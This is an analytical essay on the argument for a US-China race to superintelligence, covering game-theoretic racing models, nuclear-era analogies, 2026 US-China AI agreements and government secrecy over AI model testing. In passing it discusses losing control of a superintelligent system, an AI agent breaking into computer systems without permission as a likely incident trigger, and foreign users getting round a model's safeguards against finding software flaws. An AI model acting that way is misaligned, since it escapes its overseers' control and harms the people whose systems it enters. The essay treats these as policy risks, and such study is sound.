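American officials usually point to China when they explain why they will not slow AI companies down. In September 2026 the White House was still pressing ahead with advanced AI despite warnings from inside the industry. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* attributes this to a prevailing belief that the United States must outpace China. Trump had earlier called off signing an order on model testing because he did not want to slow innovation. The belief about China affects research whether or not it is true, because anyone who thinks a rival is about to win has a reason to avoid a three-month safety test and to avoid publishing the results.

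The argument for racing has four premises. The first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. A rival state is close to building it. The leading state can keep its lead long enough to use it. And private companies cannot manage the work alone, so the state must organise it.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that the technology would be decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for this. Military capability would have to leap forward, because rivals could match a gradual improvement as it happened. The technology would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities is not at the attacker's mercy. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), because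 countermeasures could keep even a superintelligence from hunting down submarines and mobile missiles. If he is right, AI may still matter greatly to national power, but through its use across the economy, as electricity did, and a lead of a few months would matter much less.

### Five versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence within the decade and thought its military advantage would be comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He thought American companies guarded their research so poorly that China could steal it, and he expected the government to take charge of the work in some form by 2027 or 2028. He also gave safety as a reason to race. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that a healthy lead "gives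 us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to make its systems pursue the goals people intend. The leader could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work. It wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies and a high defence priority for their supplies. It left out Aschenbrenner's idea of using some of the lead to work on safety.

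Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement of 2023, rejected a new Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agreed that superintelligence could be decisive but denied that anyone could hold a lead in it. They argued that a state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if not. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and wanted governments to turn it into stable deterrence. Without such restraint, they warned, officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Critics doubt both that sabotage would work and that governments would dare to try it. Rendall and colleagues find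 it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival doing something that looked harmless, although they think a visible surge in the rival's AI could change that.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a largely commercial race. It seeks global dominance by cutting regulation, speeding up the construction of data centres and power supplies, and exporting American AI so that other countries adopt American standards. None of these measures requires superintelligence to exist, and the plan leaves companies in charge of the work.

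The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, looks more like a state project. The order compares it in urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project and assigns it to the Department of Energy, a descendant of the Atomic Energy Commission. But the department's task is to combine the computers and data of its national laboratories so that AI can speed up scientific research, not to build a superintelligence.

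People use "the AI race" for a weapons programme, a system of deterrence, an export policy and a plan for scientific computing, and evidence for one may not apply to the others. Katzke and Futerman noted in December 2024 that most American politicians wanted to preserve a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. But because these projects share a name, an official can defend an export policy in language that suits a weapons programme, which makes a delay for testing sound like a risk to national survival when only sales are at stake.

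### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans feared a German atomic bomb for good reasons. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

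By then the United States was hardly in a race with Germany. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and handed the research to civilian bodies. Fewer than a hundred scientists formed the core of the German effort. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. The Germans had still not managed one when American troops dismantled their last reactor in April 1945.

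In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made toward a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of that year because its original purpose had gone. Few if any of his colleagues did the same, and the project tested the first bomb the following July. By then it had other purposes, including the war against Japan, and no longer depended on competition with Germany.

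The missile gap was numerically a larger error. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In February 1960 the agencies predicted 140 to 200 on launchers in mid-1961, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in that year's presidential election. Satellite photographs then showed few launch sites. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, and historians now estimate that about four were deployed. The United States already had several dozen missiles.

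The analysts had based their estimates on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and politicians treated that number as actual production. The US Air Force, which would operate the new land-based missiles, also gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Kennedy's administration soon accepted that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour, but it still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

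Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped them. The American monopoly lasted four years despite wartime secrecy and a huge industrial advantage, so it is a poor precedent for the claim that a country can hold its lead. The German and missile cases support the narrower conclusion that officials who learn they have overestimated a rival may keep the programme that the estimate justified.

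### How close China is

Analysts can test many leading AI models directly, which American intelligence could never do with Soviet missiles. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found a much smaller difference on a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead there fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Users vote for pleasant and useful conversation, so their votes are a poor guide to whether a model can carry out research or break into a computer network.

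The claim that China is close behind the United States has held up better than the fear of a German bomb in 1944 or the estimates of Soviet missiles. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that the United States remained ahead but China was near enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The gap in hardware seems larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

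These measurements cover only models that people outside the company can use, and both American and Chinese companies may have stronger ones that they have not released. The benchmarks also don't establish the military balance, because a lag of seven months could be trivial if AI improves steadily, or decisive if it begins to improve itself very quickly.

Being close also does not mean that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as though it were. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated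 actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and benefit from policies that favour growth. The Air Force was in a similar position during the missile gap.

This evidence about China's intentions is weaker than the evidence about its models. A secret programme would leave few public signs, and some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. The comparison with the missile gap is also inexact, because Kennedy said America was behind, whereas Trump says it is "leading China, and all others". On balance, American officials have said more about China's aims than the public evidence supports, but they have a reasonable case about its capabilities. Their claims about its aims could also be self-fulfilling, since Chinese leaders who believe that America is racing for dominance have a reason to start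 racing too.

### How a race changes the precautions that developers take

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

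A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

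Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.4. To beat that, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be less than 0.2. Because enmity is 0.5, losing gives it half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to cut its safety that far. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, its score would drop to 0.3. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

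In a two-team race with full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 instead has the same effect. The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead, but it also supports diplomacy that makes each side less afraid of the other's success.

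*Racing to the precipice* also finds that danger can rise as teams learn more about capabilities, which its abstract calls surprising. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 and two teams, both take every precaution and the risk is zero. If both capabilities are public, the risk averages 42% over all the capabilities the teams might have, because teams that know they are close also know how much they would gain from a small cut in safety. The increase is not always steady, though. In this example, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability, which is higher than when both are public.

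Extra teams can also increase the risk. With no information and the same values, it rises from zero with two teams to 33% with three and 50% with four. The effect is strongest when taking risks matters more than skill.

The model leaves out several things that matter between states. The losing team cannot sabotage the winner, teams cannot sign agreements, and more safety always means less speed. In practice, a company might publish a way of making AI safer that its rivals could adopt without losing time. The finding on information also does not fit the missile gap well, because satellite photographs dispelled a fear that had grown out of ignorance. Good measurements can calm two governments if they show a wide gap or a rival that is not racing, but may alarm them if they show a very close race.

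### Why winning might not protect the winner

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions, which would motivate a race, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

The first danger is war. If China's leaders believed that an American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, they would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional strikes that they hoped to keep limited. Secrecy would not prevent this, because other states can see very large data centres and measure their power use. America would lose its lead if spies could steal the research, and China would have a stronger reason to attack if they could not. China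 might hold back if it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

A project that survived this would still have to keep its system under control. By assumption, the system could overwhelm a great power's armed forces, including those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage could be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controlled system would put enormous power in the hands of the few people who ran it, which could end democracy in a country that had entered the race to protect it.

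They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their example gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, their printed table has the last two figures the wrong way round, but only the order given here fits their definition.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Inspectors would not need to be perfect to provide that much confidence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

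The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is an example from their own paper. In it, American leaders are 90% sure that they can control a superintelligence. They see a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, and they regard Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control. Racing then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and restraint a 20% chance, so a rational government races. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, but few governments can be relied on to agree with him.

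Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement can change the 20%. If inspections convinced Washington that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, restraint would be the safer choice. The dispute therefore depends on estimates of the chance of losing control of the AI and the chance of catching a state that cheats. Governments that put the chance of losing control near zero will see little reason to stop, however good the inspections are.

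Verification also looks harder than it did in 2024. Katzke and Futerman were hopeful because they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, though they did foresee that more efficient training methods, or training spread over many sites, would make control more difficult. By 2026 the companies were selling general-purpose models to millions of customers and also using AI agents to build their next models, so inspectors would have to distinguish between uses of the same machines.

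A government cannot work out whether to race without estimating the risk of losing control, so research on that risk is central to the race argument. But a race takes time and money away from this research. Rendall and colleagues add that it encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

### The calls to slow down

By 2026, some people who had supported an American lead in AI wanted development to slow down. In October 2024 Amodei had called on democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman cited him and Altman as supporters of a project led by the United States. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting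 the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would accept them too. Neither promise required a company to train its models more slowly.

Companies that are ahead may gain if everyone slows down, so their leaders' motives are open to question. Commercial gain is a weaker explanation for the views of their staff. CBS News reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

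The race argument persisted despite these appeals. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's response from mid-September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had written in August about the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The scientists who warned about nuclear weapons after 1945 had met a similar response, but in 2026 some of the warnings came from people who ran the leading projects and could, in principle, slow them down.

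### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump's formal agreement with President Xi Jinping went further than Trump's language suggested. At their White House summit in late September, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for serious incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). But the White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would trigger it, or what each side would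 have to disclose (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that both would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent that broke into computer systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the channel to cover accidents that caused serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Such an incident need not involve an enemy, so the channel could lead two security establishments to discuss loss of control over AI.

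Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing safety methods with a rival has a Cold War precedent. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal, and the same reasoning applies to AI. But the reasoning is harder to apply to model tests than to warhead locks, because a test can also reveal what the model can do.

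Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but his descriptions of the agreement's scope differed widely, from "any military decisions" to major operations. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It extended a November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

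Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. The year's fourth summit was due in Miami in December.

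The nuclear hotline also coexisted with an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working by the end of August. It was a teleprinter link, and the agreement specified the cable route, equipment and encryption. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but it didn't change what either country wanted to build, and both went on building missiles. By 1972, when they agreed to freeze the numbers, the United States had 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had about 1,600.

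The 1963 agreement also did not require either side to report an accident. The two governments added that duty in September 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They could define the event in a sentence because everyone knew what a nuclear detonation was. American and Chinese officials have not yet agreed on what would count as an equivalent AI incident.

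## Secrecy and the publication of test results

In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI, the American testing centre, to stop publishing its findings about AI models. A week earlier President Trump had ordered security agencies to build a classified test of the models' hacking ability, giving a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. These two decisions are the best evidence so far for the prediction that findings about AI's dangers will move from public reports into secret ones. The nuclear and biological precedents differ more on secrecy than on anything else, because biologists mostly judged for themselves what to publish.

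### How nuclear secrecy worked

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information, Restricted Data, that was secret from the moment it existed. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Other government information usually becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Restricted Data included all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Commission could release it only after deciding that publication would do no harm. The definition applied no matter who produced the information, so it could cover the work of a lone professor as well as that of a weapons laboratory.

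The act also cut off Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to go on collaborating after the war, but they kept the agreement secret, and Congress passed the act without knowing about it. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and Congress restored most of the exchange in 1958. The exclusion delayed Britain's program and made it more expensive but did not stop it. It did nothing to hinder the Soviet Union, whose spies had already collected much of what its physicists needed.

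Americans who wanted access had to pass an FBI investigation of their character, associations and loyalty. "Associations" was a broad term, and his friendships with communists counted heavily against Oppenheimer in 1954.

The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) traces nuclear secrecy in the United States from 1939, when a few physicists tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing on fission, to the present. In his account, officials and scientists argued about secrecy throughout and never settled on one policy, and many of the people who ran the system thought too much was secret. Several episodes from this history bear on AI testing.

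In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. In August 1945, within days of the attack on Nagasaki, the US Army released the Smyth Report, the official history of the bomb project. It explained the physics and the organisation of the project but left out how the weapons were built. Scientists could then discuss anything in the report, so it marked the limits of secrecy as well as publicising the project.

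Secrecy restricted public debate about the hydrogen bomb. When Oppenheimer's committee advised against building it in 1949, its members could not put their case to the public, and most Americans first heard of the argument after a senator let it slip on television. In spring 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* cut technical passages from an article on the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, although the information had already been published, and officials supervised the burning of 3,000 copies. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over thousands of square miles, but the commission did not publish an account of how far such fallout could reach until February 1955. By then the physicist Ralph Lapp, who had left the government, had worked out much of it from reports on a contaminated Japanese fishing boat.

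Physics flourished in these years despite secrecy, which did more damage in subjects close to weapons. Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told KMS Industries, a private company that had funded its own research on fusing hydrogen with lasers, that its ideas were Restricted Data. The commission let the work continue only under an agreement with the government.

#### *The Progressive* and information that nobody leaked

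The strongest challenge to the system came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens from judging nuclear policy. The government asked a court to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of where Morland had found it.

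Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in March. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would violate *The Progressive*'s right to publish, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much the same design. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeal court decided whether the government can treat a citizen's own deductions as secret from the moment they are made.

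The case matters for AI because companies produce most of the sensitive information about their models. No American law makes AI research secret from its creation. The president's classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they let officials classify CAISI's results but not a university's test of the same model. Secrecy about AI therefore depends more on who does the testing than nuclear secrecy did. If only the developer and a government agency have access to an unreleased model, the government can keep test results from the public without any new law, as long as the developer also stays quiet.

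### Voluntary review in biology

In biology, authors and journals, rather than the government, have generally decided what to publish. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US National Research Council asked a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink how to keep research from helping terrorists. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), the committee's report, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. The committee recommended that scientists at each institution review such work before it began, but it left decisions about publication to authors and journals. It also proposed a national advisory board, which the government then set up. The board could recommend changes to a paper but not impose them.

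In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. Health researchers watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses needed those details, and officials could not find a workable way to give the full papers only to them. Both papers appeared in 2012, after the board reviewed revised versions in March and supported publishing them in full, unanimously for one and by twelve votes to six for the other.

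Oversight of biological research relied on scientists' cooperation, but it was less voluntary than it looked because most of them needed government money. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments. Findings were still public by default, and anyone who wanted to withhold one had to justify doing so, whereas under the Atomic Energy Act the person who wanted to publish had to justify it.

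### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has features of both systems. It gave officials 60 days to set up the following process.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified way of measuring how capable AI models are in cyber operations.
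2. They determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials.
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
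5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

The 30 days are easy to misread. They run up to the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The draft that Trump had earlier declined to sign allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). (The Brennan Center is a legal research institute in New York.)

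The wording of the NSA's power is also unclear. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to setting the threshold, which the previous sentence discusses. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes it to mean that the director also decides whether a given model crosses the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945 partly to argue for less secrecy, reads the order the same way in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It objects that one official would both set the standard and apply it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

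The order rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under the nuclear system, by contrast, private companies could not build a reactor without a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer may decline to take part in a voluntary programme. In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, anyone can download, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Reviewers can do less about such models because developers cannot recall them, but these are also the models that attackers can most easily modify.

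#### The NSA as tester and customer

Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he would not say which companies had agreed. He also did not confirm that the voluntary reviews had begun. The NSA is clearly qualified for the work because few other bodies know as much about breaking into computers, and its secret knowledge of foreign hacking lets it judge whether a model adds to what an enemy can already do.

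But the agency also wants to use the models. According to ExecutiveGov, Kosiba said the pace of improvement was pushing the agency to acquire AI more aggressively. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, three days after the order, told security agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to their staff. An agency that tests a product and also hopes to buy it may judge strictly whether the product works, but it has less reason to care whether the public learns of a weakness, especially one it could use against a foreign government.

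In late June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found the designation unconstitutional.

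### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials, who included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

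The reported reason does not fully explain the decision. A model that can help with a cyberattack can do so whether or not CAISI describes it, so any danger from publishing would have to come from the information in the reports. Criminals could, for example, learn which model to use. They might have learned this from CAISI's 2025 report on the weak safeguards of DeepSeek's models, although anyone could test those models themselves.

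CAISI had not published most of its work even before the halt, so the secrecy did not all begin with the order. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, some of these involved unreleased models, companies supplied versions with weaker safeguards for testing, and the agreements already allowed tests in classified settings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

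#### Senator Budd's objection

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and agreed that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he asked the officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers and companies built on it. He emphasised CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

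Budd thus used the race with China to argue for openness. A report on a rival's weaknesses helps American companies sell their own models, and both evaluations he cited were about DeepSeek. His argument gives the government less reason to publish an unflattering report on an American model, which people worried about that model would most need.

The limited record since June fits this pattern. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, says that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. But it did publish its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out in the month of the halt, so the ban cannot have covered everything. One assessment is too little to establish a policy of hiding only American results, but no comparable assessment of a new American model is known to have appeared.

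### The restriction on foreign users of Claude Fable 5

Three days after the *Journal*'s report, the government briefly limited access to a model that was already on sale. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, told Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all foreign nationals. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. The Brennan Center says the apparent reason was a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get round the safeguards meant to stop the model from finding software flaws.

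The restriction did not last, but it resembles the 1946 act more closely than anything in the executive order does. It sorted people by nationality, so it treated a Canadian hospital's security team the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. It also shows that the voluntary process settled little. The order had given the Commerce Department only a consulting role and disclaimed any power to license models, yet ten days later the department used export law to withdraw a model. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for review would have to consider that.

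### A framework that stayed unpublished

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework was not (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review's results or disclose that it had taken place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

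Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies took part and what law authorised the scheme (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from it except that Kratsios and another White House official had taken part in the discussions.

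The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

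| Records withheld | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework for covered models | 7 | 31 July | National security, cyber information-sharing law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, cyber information-sharing law, commercial confidentiality |

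The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Constantin reported that the framework was unclassified in August, so either officials classified it afterwards or the August description was imprecise. The dates of the messages show that officials were approving partners for early access to a covered model from 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern the choice.

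The commercial argument for withholding the names has some force, since the government said they came from companies' confidential customer lists, but it doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners. A hospital that wants early access so it can repair its systems cannot find out how to qualify.

In November the framework was still secret and CAISSI had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center saw a wider effort to present model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

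### What still came out

The government still published some work on AI. In late July NIST, the centre's parent agency, announced a new platform for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). On 28 October the data company Scale AI, in partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). CAISSI also issued guidance that autumn on incidents during training and testing.

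These publications were mostly tools and advice. They are valuable because they help others test models, but they do not include the results of the government's own tests. A weapons laboratory would be doing something similar if it published its designs for radiation detectors but kept its fallout readings secret.

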